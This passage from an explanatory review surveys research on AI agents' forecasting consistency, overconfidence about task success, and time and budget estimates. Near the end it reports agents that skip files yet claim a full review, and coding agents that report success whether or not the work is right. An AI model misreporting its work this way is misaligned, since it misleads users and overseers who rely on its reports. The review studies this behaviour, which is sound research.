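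Newer models still contradict themselves when they answer related questions separately. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and asked it about events and their opposites. The sum of the two forecasts typically differed from 100% by about 22 percentage points (a mean squared difference of 0.047). For sets of three or more outcomes, exactly one of which had to happen, the typical gap was about 47 points. An agent that estimates the chances of its steps and of its whole plan in separate calls could therefore produce inconsistent estimates, even if it would notice the conflict when shown them together.

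### Are more consistent models more accurate?

Paleka and colleagues compared the inconsistency of up to 14 forecasters, each a model with or without written reasoning, with their Brier scores. A high correlation means that the more inconsistent forecasters were also less accurate.

Consistency on the two-event chain rule was the best predictor of accuracy on the Metaculus and Manifold questions, with a correlation of 0.92. On the news questions, its correlation was 0.71. The check on the bounds for "A and B" had correlations of 0.68 and 0.54, respectively. The check on an event and its opposite had a correlation of 0.60 on the Metaculus and Manifold questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where forecasters that did better on this check tended to be less accurate. The chain rule check probably works better partly because a model can't pass it by staying close to 50%.

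General ability may explain part of the relationship, because a stronger model is likely to be both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, also correlated with Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. These correlations are well below those for the chain rule, so consistency probably provides some extra information. But there were few forecasters and many checks, so one check could have correlated strongly with accuracy partly by luck. The comparison is also between models, so it doesn't show that a given model's forecasts are more accurate on the questions where they are consistent.

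### What happens when researchers make forecasts consistent?

If inconsistent forecasts tend to be inaccurate, making them consistent might improve them. Paleka and colleagues tried this with a method called ArbitrageForecaster. It generates questions related to the original one and prompts the model to forecast all of them. It then adjusts the forecasts to the consistent set of prices that the bettor would trade towards, and keeps the adjusted forecast for the original question.

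In the interest-rate example, the forecasts of 60%, 50% and 40% become 63%, 56% and 35%. The new set is certain to be better overall on the logarithmic score, which rewards giving a high probability to what happens. The improvement equals the bettor's guaranteed profit. However, any single forecast can get worse: if the bank doesn't cut rates, 63% was a worse forecast of a cut than 60%.

Paleka and colleagues tried only a few kinds of repair, all with GPT-4o-mini, because repairing forecasts to satisfy all ten checks for four rounds would have cost about $2,500 per question. One repair made the forecast consistent with the forecast for the opposite event, and another made it consistent with the forecast for a reworded question. The third used a second event B and the rule that P(A) must equal P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B). These are the results on the news questions after four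 rounds of each repair.

| | No repair | Opposite event | Rewording | Second event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails opposite-event check | 43% | 9% | 44% | 53% |
| Fails rewording check | 27% | 17% | 3% | 18% |
| Fails bounds on "A and B" | 20% | 65% | 12% | 5% |
| Fails two-event chain rule | 88% | 96% | 95% | 87% |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.173 |

Repairing one kind of inconsistency could make another much worse. After the model's forecasts were adjusted to agree with its forecasts for opposite events, they broke the bounds on "A and B" more than three times as often and were less accurate. This may be because the model also underestimated the chance that a combined event would not happen. If it gave "both" a 20% chance and "not both" a 40% chance, the repair would raise "both" to 38%, which could easily exceed the forecast for one of the two events. The other two repairs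 improved accuracy slightly, but Paleka and colleagues saw no reliable gain across their experiments.

Yuan and colleagues had more success by using the reasoning behind the forecasts as well as the numbers. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the opposite question, a set of alternative outcomes, and a logical chain of broader or narrower claims. GPT-5.1 researched and forecast each one separately. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then read all the forecasts and their reasoning and produced new forecasts. Yuan and colleagues had trained it to make forecasts that were accurate, consistent, and close to the originals.

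They tested the method on 1,587 questions published after the Qwen model was released. The Brier score improved from 0.152 to 0.138, and inconsistency fell by 82% to 90%, depending on the measure. The typical gap for an event and its opposite shrank from 22 points to about 7. When they left out the written reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7% instead of 9.3%. When two forecasts conflict, something is wrong, but the conflict alone doesn't reveal which forecast to change. The reasoning may reveal, for example, that one relied on an outdated article.

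Their comparisons also show that perfect consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. Moving each set of forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. A language model without special training also removed every violation when it revised the forecasts, but made the Brier score 4.0% worse. Averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 on the same question improved the score by 6.6%, although many contradictions remained.

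The averaging result also suggests that the contradictions weren't all random. If they had come only from independent variation between runs, averaging ten runs should have cut the typical gap by at least two thirds, but violations fell by 42% for sets of outcomes that must add up to 100% and by 53% for logical chains. Averaging several estimates from an agent would therefore probably reduce the inconsistency but leave much of it.

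Yuan and colleagues didn't train or test their method on the chain rule, so it is unclear whether the method would fix the mistake in the interest-rate example.

### How accurate are forecasts of pairs?

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that regularly publishes new forecasting questions, directly tested how accurately models forecast combined events. Each round originally had 1,000 questions, half of which were pairs of ordinary questions from the same source. For every pair, a model had to forecast four outcomes: both events, only the first, only the second, and neither.

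Some questions came from prediction markets and similar sites. Others came from databases of things like share prices, temperatures and chess ratings. The database questions required forecasts for eight future dates, so each pair of these questions needed 32 numbers.

To do well, a model had to judge how strongly the two events were related. In one pair, the events were two French weather stations each being warmer on a later date. The same weather often affects both stations, so multiplying the separate probabilities would probably underestimate the probability that both would be warmer.

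Karger and colleagues compared the models with the general public and with superforecasters, people who have done consistently well in forecasting tournaments. To save expert time, they asked people only about the individual events, then multiplied the two forecasts for each pair as if the events were independent. This puts people at a disadvantage because it ignores anything they knew about how the events were related.

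Even so, the models fell further behind superforecasters. On single questions, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had 0.122. With pairs of questions included, superforecasters had 0.076 and the best model, GPT-4o, had 0.130, so the gap roughly doubled.

Brier scores for pairs and single questions aren't directly comparable, because a pair has four possible outcomes, each less likely than a typical single event. A forecaster who knows nothing can score 0.250 on single questions by answering 50%, and 0.188 on pairs by giving each outcome 25%. The slides for Karger, Bastani and colleagues' 2025 presentation of *ForecastBench* give separate averages for the database questions. Removing the single questions' contribution from the combined averages gives these approximate scores for pairs.

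| Brier score, database questions | Single questions | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (multiplied for pairs) | 0.118 | 0.082 |
| General public (multiplied for pairs) | 0.153 | 0.108 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.138 | 0.159 |
| GPT-4o | 0.161 | 0.179 |
| Same chance for every outcome | 0.250 | 0.188 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more accurate than the public on single questions but much less accurate on pairs of questions. GPT-4o was barely more accurate than giving every outcome a 25% chance. Multiplying the public's single-question forecasts worked so well, even though they were less accurate than Claude's, that Claude would probably have done better by multiplying its own single-question forecasts.

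This suggests that the models didn't just assume the events were independent. If Claude had multiplied its single forecasts, its score on pairs should have been closer to the public's. It may have adjusted badly for how the events were related, or it may have made mistakes because it had to give 32 numbers at once. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare each model's answers with the products of its own single forecasts, and ask for one combination at a time.

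ForecastBench appears to have since dropped the pairs. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes rounds of 500 questions, half from markets and half from databases, which matches the original set without its 500 pairs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also lists only market and database questions in its description of the benchmark.

Models have since improved a lot on single questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025) still ranked superforecasters above every model, but the institute, which runs ForecastBench, has since published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Parity on single questions doesn't establish parity on combinations, because the 2024 results show that a model can forecast single events better than the public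 and still do worse on pairs.

### Why an agent's own plan is different

Consistent forecasts can all be wrong, like those of an agent that is 100% confident in every step of a plan that is likely to fail. These results also may not apply to an agent forecasting its own work, because the agent influences the outcome. It can't stop a central bank from raising rates, but it can rerun a failed test or choose an easier fix for the login bug, so its forecast has to account for its ability to notice and repair mistakes. It also has information that an outside forecaster lacks, such as which files it has read and which of its edits have already failed.

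An agent has less help from other people than models had in these forecasting tests. The highest-scoring models in the original ForecastBench results saw the human crowd's forecast for each market question, and Prophet Arena supplied market prices. Nobody runs a market on whether an agent will fix a particular bug, so the agent has to work out from its own record how often similar jobs succeed. Most plans also have many more steps than the two or three events in these tests.

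## Can agents predict whether they will complete a task?

To predict whether it will complete a task, an agent has to know what it can do. Researchers have mostly studied this on coding tasks, because automatic tests can show whether the agent succeeded. Agents in these studies usually expected to succeed far more often than they did.

### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult changes to real software. The average task involves changing 107 lines in about four files. For each attempt, they asked a second copy of the same model for the chance of success. This copy could read files but couldn't edit them or run tests, and what it saw depended on when they asked:

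- Before the work, it saw the task description and the existing code.
- During the work, it saw the record of the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the agent's steps.
- After the work, it saw the finished patch, which is the set of changes the agent had made to the code. One prompt asked it to review the patch, and another asked it to look for bugs.

| Average stated chance of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
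|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| 25% of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| 50% of the way through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| 75% of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work, review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **True success rate** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

The overestimates are too large to be due to chance. With 100 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex's true success rate on similar work could plausibly be between 26% and 45%, but not 73%. Both before and after the work, all three models had Brier scores (0.26 to 0.77) worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. Most of the errors were overestimates. Of the estimates for failed attempts, 62% put the chance of success at 70% or more, while only 11% of those for successful attempts put it below 30%.

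Each model was judging the work of its own copy, so favouritism could explain the overconfidence. To check this, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro judge each other's patches on 25 tasks. GPT's average estimate of the chance of success was 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's. But Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, at 91%, compared with 72% for its own. Both models therefore ranked the two sets in the order that the true success rates suggest, but were still far too optimistic about each set.

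### Can the estimates tell success from failure?

An overconfident agent can still be useful if it is more confident in the attempts that succeed. These agents were at most slightly more confident in the attempts that succeeded. The table gives AUROC, with 95% confidence intervals where Kaddour and colleagues report them.

| AUROC | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
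| Before the work | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| After, review | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| After, look for bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

The intervals are wide because each model succeeded on only 22 to 35 tasks. Just one of the seven intervals lies entirely above 0.5, so most results are compatible with both guessing and a moderately useful signal.

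All three models predicted success slightly better before starting the work than when reviewing the finished patch, even though the reviewer had strictly more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the model gave a 45% chance of success because the right name for the setting would be hard to find. After reading a neat patch, it gave 82%, but the patch failed.

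But the differences are small, and three models would all differ in the same direction by chance about a quarter of the time, so the data can't establish that seeing the patch makes predictions worse. It is still surprising that seeing the patch didn't clearly help, since the patch is what the tests evaluate.

### Doubt in the middle of a run

Confidence dropped during 97% of Claude's attempts and 71% of GPT's. It fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so a drop would be a poor signal for stopping bad runs early. Average confidence in the two groups stayed within five percentage points, and Claude's fell slightly more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points). Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 a quarter of the way through to 0.64 at the halfway point.

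The general decline in the estimates improved their calibration but didn't make them more informative. GPT's ECE at the 75% mark and Claude's at the 50% mark were both 0.19, lower than for any estimate either model gave before or after the work. Claude's average estimate then kept falling, to 17%, which was too low, and rose again, to 61%, once the model saw the finished patch. The prompt may explain part of this swing, because the mid-run version included an instruction to consider signs of confusion. The model also saw all the agent's false starts in the mid-run record, but only the final result in the patch.

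Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the opposite trend when they asked the working agent itself. They ran ten OpenAI and Claude models, counting different reasoning settings separately, on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software issues from GitHub. After each tool call, the agent estimated its chance of succeeding within its limit of 70 calls. All ten were overconfident, and every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident.

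The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and more slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Their discrimination between success and failure therefore improved at first, then fell below its starting level as confidence in the failing runs caught up. For several of these models, it recovered when they were asked to reflect on the answer they had submitted. Most of the OpenAI models instead improved step by step. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than after their first tool call.

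The two studies used different models and benchmarks, so they can't show whether who gives the estimate affects whether it rises or falls. They show that a falling estimate partway through a run may be weak evidence about that run. To interpret it, a developer would first have to know how the estimate usually changes for that model and prompt.

*Last Step Matters* (2026), which collected confidence alongside each tool call, reaches a similar conclusion about early estimates. Average confidence was 77% halfway through a run and 65% at the end, while the success rate was 31%. At both points the ECE equals the difference between average confidence and the success rate, which can happen only if agents are overconfident at every level of confidence they express. The estimates predicted failure poorly for most of the run and improved sharply near completion. These late estimates were better than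 those Kaddour and colleagues found, perhaps because an agent at the end of its own run has often seen test results that the reviewing copy in their study had not.

Agents also tend to recognise a hopeless run too late to save much of the budget. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs to five models and asked at every turn how much more budget the task would need, or whether it was now impossible. On runs that failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had been spent. That rate dropped steeply only in the last fifth of the run.

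### Does looking for bugs help?

Kaddour and colleagues' bug-finding prompt told the model to search for flaws in the patch before estimating. One patch that failed was supposed to include a certain identifier in an online library's search results. The ordinary reviewer judged the one-line change sensible and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer followed the code further, found that a later function would drop the identifier, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

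Across all tasks, the prompt cut ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, and raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. When estimates are much too high, lowering all of them can improve calibration even if the model gets no better at distinguishing patches that pass from patches that fail. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the estimates fell for each group.

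| Average drop in the estimate | Patches that passed | Patches that failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

The prompt just lowered all of GPT's estimates. A standard formula that rescales estimates to fit observed results did this better and without a second review. It brought ECE down to 0.01, but answering 35% for every task would score about the same. For Gemini and Claude, estimates dropped more on failed patches, which suggests that the search found real problems. Neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09), so this needs a larger test.

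Asking several models for a second opinion wouldn't have helped much without the bug-finding prompt. On 87% of tasks, all three models agreed before the work began about whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those agreements were correct. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of those agreements were correct.

### Do newer or reasoning models do better?

In a simpler experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks, then had them attempt the tasks separately. They turned reasoning off so that a model couldn't solve a task in its hidden reasoning before predicting. Every model was overconfident, though most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't.

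More capable Claude models were steadily less overconfident. Their discrimination also seemed to improve, but from a low start, and most of them still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models. The Llama and GPT families showed no trend. On the longer SWE-bench tasks, reasoning models predicted their success about as well as other models or worse, although Barkan and colleagues had expected them to do better. In a separate experiment with paid coding jobs, every model stayed overconfident even after failing half of the time.

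Those models all date from 2025 or earlier. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested a related skill in some newer agents, judging their own work. The agents had to rebuild a program from scratch, given only its documentation and a version they could run but not read. Hidden tests then scored the result, and the agents scored their own work from 0 to 100. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 overrated themselves by about 20 points on average, and their self-ratings were only weakly related to how well they had done on each task. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself, but Opus 5 usually underrated itself. An earlier write-up of the project, *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, gives the average gaps for the last two models, which allows a rough comparison.

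| | Actual score | Self-score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61 | about 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65 | about 85 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82 | about 89 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97 | about 82–86 |

The actual scores span 36 points, while the self-scores span only about nine. Opus 5 may therefore appear to underrate itself mainly because its work improved while its self-score stayed at Opus 4.8's level. Its actual score of 97 also left almost no room for it to overrate itself.

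The change of question is another possible cause. The two older models had to print a score at the end of the task, while the two newer ones got a separate message afterwards asking how well they had done. A reader of the earlier write-up pointed out that this question may suggest that something is wrong. Opus 5 also overrated itself at least once. When it and Sol tried to rebuild the PHP programming language, both gave themselves about 70, but their actual scores were 7 and 14.5. The self-assigned scores also rate quality rather than the chance of success, so they don't directly measure confidence in completing the whole task.

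In *Blind Spots* (2026), models read the description of a command-line task and estimated their probability of solving it before taking any action. On one benchmark, the open model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder benchmark, the gaps were 15 and 41 points. All the models lowered their estimates for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

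Some of the overconfidence measured in this research probably comes from the difficulty of the benchmarks. People build benchmarks to be difficult, so an agent that was well calibrated on a developer's everyday jobs would look overconfident on SWE-bench Pro. But this explanation works only if the agent can't detect that the benchmark tasks are harder than usual. In the comparison above, the models in *Blind Spots* evidently could detect this, but they still didn't adjust their confidence enough.

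Newer agents' written reports have a similar problem. The Tara Research Team (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files. In 68% of runs the agent didn't read every file, and in 80% of those runs it claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read everything. An agent that doesn't disclose a gap might still give a cautious estimate if asked, but a user who reads only its final message is misled.

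Training may contribute to this. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) had an agent carry out business tasks by writing code, and it almost always reported success, whether or not the result was right. Mistakes such as a wrong field name produced an error message, but code that ran and broke a company policy usually didn't. The paper suggests that coding agents learn in training, where tests pass and errors disappear, to treat a task as done once their code runs.

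### The planning fallacy

People tend to make a comparable mistake about time, underestimating how long their own tasks will take even when they know that similar tasks overran. Kahneman and Tversky named this the *planning fallacy* in the 1970s. In a 1994 study, psychology students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average and took 56. Even their worst-case estimates averaged only 49 days. In another study, students gave dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure they would finish a project. They finished by those dates 13%, 19% and 45% of the time.

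The bias applies to people's own tasks, but they tend to overestimate how long someone else will take. People also set aside less time for a whole task than the total they set aside for its separate parts.

Language models often err in the other direction, overestimating how long they will need. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models to estimate their times on 68 tasks, most of which took them between a second and a minute and a half. The typical estimate was 6.1 times too long for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. The paper's headline figure of a four- to sevenfold overestimate applies only to these two models. The two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, typically guessed too low, and their guesses were almost unrelated to the actual times.

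GPT-5 seems to have judged how long a task would take by how hard it sounded. Garikaparthi picked 11 pairs of tasks in which the harder-sounding one was quicker, and GPT-5 wrongly chose that one as the longer task in nine of them. In six longer tasks with tools, estimates made before the work were off by a factor of five to ten. Estimates made afterward were no better. GPT-4o said that tasks which had run for ten minutes had taken 30 seconds.

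More recent agents make more accurate forecasts. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko collected forecasts for 222 tasks and timed the agents in separate runs without a time limit.

| | Median forecast | Median actual time | Forecasts that were too long | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 63% | 1.3 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 66% | 1.4 times |
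| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 83% | about 3 times |

Individual forecasts were still rough, and typically missed by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8 in one direction or the other.

### Pessimistic about time, optimistic about success

Agents can overestimate both how long a task will take and how likely they are to complete it. A time estimate depends on the worker's speed as well as the amount of work, and agents have little direct evidence about their own speed. They learned how long tasks take largely from text about people, and they can't observe how quickly they generate text, which varies with the hardware they run on. Newer models partly allow for being fast. An earlier version of Fable, for example, estimated that a skilled professional would need about four times as long as it would.

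When researchers instead ask how much work a task will take, agents guess too low, as people do about time. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), eight models inspected a coding task and then estimated how many tokens they would use on it. All eight underestimated. Part of the error may arise because an agent rereads its growing record at every step, and providers count those tokens each time. But the models also underestimated how much text they would write. In *BAGEN*, all five models underestimated the remaining budget more often than they overestimated it in all four settings, one of which was a simulated warehouse where the budget included money and storage space rather than tokens.

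Suppose an agent expects to write half as much text as it will need, and thinks each word takes six times as long to write as it does. Its time estimate will be three times too long, even though it has underestimated the amount of work. An agent that underestimates the work will probably also overlook some of the ways it can go wrong, and so overestimate its chance of success.

Researchers also time people and agents differently. They time a student until the thesis is finished, but an agent only until it stops, whether or not its work is right. An agent that wrongly believes it is done will therefore stop sooner than it predicted and fail a task it expected to pass. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol often stopped after about half an hour when rebuilding programs, almost regardless of how complex the program was. But stopping too soon can't be the main cause of failure everywhere. When Ofengenden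 and Andriushchenko asked agents to work longer, typically 16 times as long, the score rose on only about a quarter of the tasks.

### Overconfidence is not yet a compounding error

An agent whose confidence in completing a task exceeds its success rate is overconfident, but it may still have combined the chances of its steps correctly. GPT-5.2-Codex, for example, gave an estimate of 73% and succeeded 35% of the time. If each task had twenty independent steps that all had to succeed, the true success rate per step would be 94.9%. An agent that put each step at 98.4% and multiplied correctly would get about 73%, so its only error would be in the step estimates. An agent could also reach 73% by knowing the true step rate but barely lowering it for the length of the task, or by judging that the patch looked right without considering steps at all.

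To tell these agents apart, researchers need to measure their confidence in each step and in the whole task during the same attempts. Barkan and colleagues asked agents for a numerical confidence estimate after every tool call, but always about the whole task.

If agents were overconfident mainly because they neglect the steps ahead, their overconfidence should shrink once the work is done and no steps remain. In Kaddour and colleagues' results, GPT's signed gap was 35 points before the work and 38 points after it, and Claude's was 37 and 34. Gemini's shrank from 77 to 55, but its initial estimates were almost 100%. For GPT and Claude, then, much of the overconfidence seems to be about whether finished work is correct. This could still involve a compounding error, because a patch has to meet several requirements at once, and a reviewer who finds each of them probably met can still forget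 to multiply the probabilities.

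## Does the error lie in the steps or in combining them?

An agent that expects to finish 73% of its tasks but finishes only 35% could be making at least four different mistakes. Consider again a plan of twenty independent steps with a 95% chance each, which succeeds 36% of the time. An agent might overestimate its chances in these ways:

- *Inflated steps.* It gives each step a 99% chance, multiplies correctly and gets 82%.
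- *Failure to combine.* It gives each step the correct 95%, but gives the whole plan 90% because it doesn't multiply.
- *Omitted steps.* It thinks of only eight of the twenty steps and gets 66%.
- *Failure to learn from a long run.* It starts with the correct 36% and repeats that figure after forty steps, although few runs that take so long succeed.

Errors in estimating steps and errors in combining those estimates need different remedies. Teaching an agent to multiply won't help much if its step estimates are inflated, and better step estimates won't help if it ignores them when it judges the whole plan. The two errors can also offset each other. For example, an agent that underestimates each step's chance of success can still get the whole plan's chance about right if it forgets some of the steps.

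### Two estimates at every step

Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step to estimate the chance that the current action was right and the chance that the whole task would succeed. Two models played the household game ALFWorld. Two others answered 300 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one article. They had at most six steps for each question to search and answer.

The table gives the signed gap for whole-task confidence. For HotpotQA, "early" means the first two steps and "late" means step 4 onwards. For ALFWorld, they mean the first ten and last ten of the 50 allowed steps.

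| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +0.301 | +0.832 |

All four models were overconfident late in a run, but two were underconfident at the start. Gemini answered more questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B (72% against 66%) but was overconfident at every step. It rarely needed more than three steps, so its late figure comes from only 13 estimates, and the true gap between its confidence and accuracy late in a run could plausibly be anywhere from 33 to 84 points.

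The step-by-step figures for Qwen2.5-32B give a better idea of where its overconfidence began.

| Step | Runs still going | Average stated chance of success | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 49% | 66% |
| 2 | 299 | 63% | 66% |
| 3 | 256 | 84% | 68% |
| 4 | 55 | 62% | 35% |
| 5 | 29 | 56% | 28% |
| 6 | 15 | 45% | 13% |

If the agent were failing to combine uncertainty across steps, it should be most overconfident at the start, when every step is still ahead. But at step 1 it was 17 points too pessimistic. It became overconfident at step 3, when 201 of the 256 remaining runs ended with the agent submitting its answer, so most of the estimates at that step were about an answer it had already settled on, with no further steps to allow for.

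*Mind the Generation Process* (Han, Li et al., 2025) reports a similar pattern within single answers. It tests two existing methods for estimating, partway through an answer, how likely the answer is to be correct. On school maths problems and common-sense questions, ECE was higher near the end of the answer than after its first paragraph in nine of twelve combinations of method, model and question set. Ignoring the remaining work would instead make ECE higher after the first paragraph. But ECE doesn't show whether estimates were too high or too low, and all three models were small.

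### Why a long run is bad news

Successful runs usually end early, so most runs still going at a late step will fail. Suppose that of an agent's 100 runs, 50 succeed within 30 steps and 50 fail at the 50-step limit. If the agent estimates a 50% chance of success at every step of every run, it is calibrated at step 1 but overconfident by 50 percentage points at step 41.

The gap can therefore grow even if the agent doesn't become more confident. If the agent's estimate never changes, the gap can grow by at most the agent's overall success rate, because the success rate of the remaining runs can't fall below zero. For Qwen3.5-9B in ALFWorld, that limit is 51 points and the gap grew by 54, so nearly all of the growth could have come from successful runs ending while the agent's estimates stayed about the same.

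Llama's gap grew by 53 points, although its success rate was only 32%. Its average estimate must have been at most 62% in the first ten steps and at least 83% in the last ten. Either its estimates rose as its runs continued, or they were higher from the start in the runs that later failed. In both cases, a developer who trusted its late estimates would have been badly misled.

The selection effect explains how the gap arises, but the agent can see how many steps it has taken and could lower its estimate accordingly. Qwen2.5-32B's estimates were lower in longer runs, averaging 84% at step 3 and 45% at step 6, but the share of runs that succeeded fell further, from 68% to 13%. The estimates that Kaddour and colleagues collected for coding runs also mostly fell as the work went on.

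Applying the same correction to every estimate doesn't remove this mistake. Lin and colleagues fitted a single conversion from stated confidence to actual success across all the HotpotQA steps. Overall ECE fell from 0.125 to 0.028, but the corrected estimates were still 26 points too high at step 4 and 41 points too high at step 6. There were so few of these late estimates that they hardly affected overall ECE.

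### When step confidence is too low

In ALFWorld, the agents' confidence in single steps was too low. Qwen3.5-9B's signed gap for steps was −0.225 in the first ten steps and −0.311 in the last ten, and it was negative at all 50 steps. Llama's gaps over the same ranges were −0.107 and −0.133. Overconfidence in single steps therefore can't explain why these agents were so overconfident about the whole task late in a run.

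Qwen also doesn't seem to have multiplied its step confidences to get its whole-task estimate. About 96% of its steps counted as right, so its step confidence must have averaged roughly 65% near the end. If it expected to need five more steps, multiplying would have given about a 12% chance of success, but its actual estimates averaged at least 42%.

However, the step confidences may be less pessimistic than they look. Even a step that changed nothing counted as right, so if the agent took the question to mean "will this action help?", 65% could be accurate or even too high. The agents were also confident in some of their mistakes. On the first wrong step of a run, Qwen's confidence averaged 86%, which is higher than usual for Qwen, and Llama's averaged 84%, which is about its usual level.

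Multiplying the step probabilities may also not have been correct, because agents in ALFWorld can undo a wrong step. A fairer test of the arithmetic needs a task in which every part must be right the first time.

### Four questions in a row

Lin and colleagues ran such a test with Qwen2.5-32B. They put unrelated questions into chains of four, and a chain succeeded only if all four answers were right. Some chains contained maths word problems and others contained trivia. The model answered the four questions either in one conversation or in separate ones, with 150 chains for each version. It stated its confidence in each answer, and the researchers multiplied the four confidence values.

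| | Single answers that were right | Average product of the four confidences | Chains with all four right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, one conversation | 78% | 84% | 42% |
| Maths, separate conversations | 79% | 91% | 38% |
| Trivia, one conversation | 74% | 65% | 29% |
| Trivia, separate conversations | 73% | about 75% | 29% |

Even when the multiplication was correct, the estimates were about twice as high as they should have been, because the model was overconfident about each answer. In the first row, a product of 84% corresponds to about 96% confidence per question, but the model was right 78% of the time. Over four questions, that 18-point error grew to 42 points.

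That row was also the only one in which errors were measurably correlated, so it allows the overestimate to be split in two. Multiplying the true success rates of the four questions gives 37.2%. The model's product was 84.0%, so inflated steps added 46.8 points. The model actually got all four right 42.0% of the time, because its errors tended to fall in the same chains. This dependence reduced the overestimate by 4.8 points:

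0.840 − 0.420 = 0.468 − 0.048

Positive dependence between steps can't explain why an agent that multiplies step probabilities is overconfident. Its effect here was also uncertain, because the correlation was barely distinguishable from zero.

A simple correction that ignored dependence between steps also worked. The researchers fitted a formula to a few summary figures for each chain, such as its average and lowest confidence, and ECE fell from 0.36–0.53 to 0.04–0.18. The error came mainly from inflated confidence in the individual steps.

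This experiment shows that inflated estimates for individual steps are enough to produce a large overestimate, even with perfect arithmetic. It can't show whether the model would have done the arithmetic itself, because nobody asked the model for the chance that all four answers were right.

### What inflates an estimate?

An agent's confidence may depend on the kind of tool it just used. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, under three conditions: without tools, with a tool, and with a tool after training to use it. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a Python interpreter for maths. They compared the model's confidence only on questions it got wrong under all three conditions, so its confidence should ideally have been low in each.

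| Average confidence in wrong answers | No tool | With the tool | With the tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (search) | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA (search) | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 (Python) | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| AIME 2025 (Python) | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| MATH-500 (Python) | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Searching made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues blame the noise in search results, which often contain something that seems to support an answer, whereas code gives clear feedback such as an error message. That is plausible, but the model used search for factual questions and code for maths questions, so the difference could partly be due to the subject. Confidence on the maths questions also started at 97%, so it could hardly have risen. Even the lowest confidence in the table, 87%, is far too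 high for answers that were all wrong.

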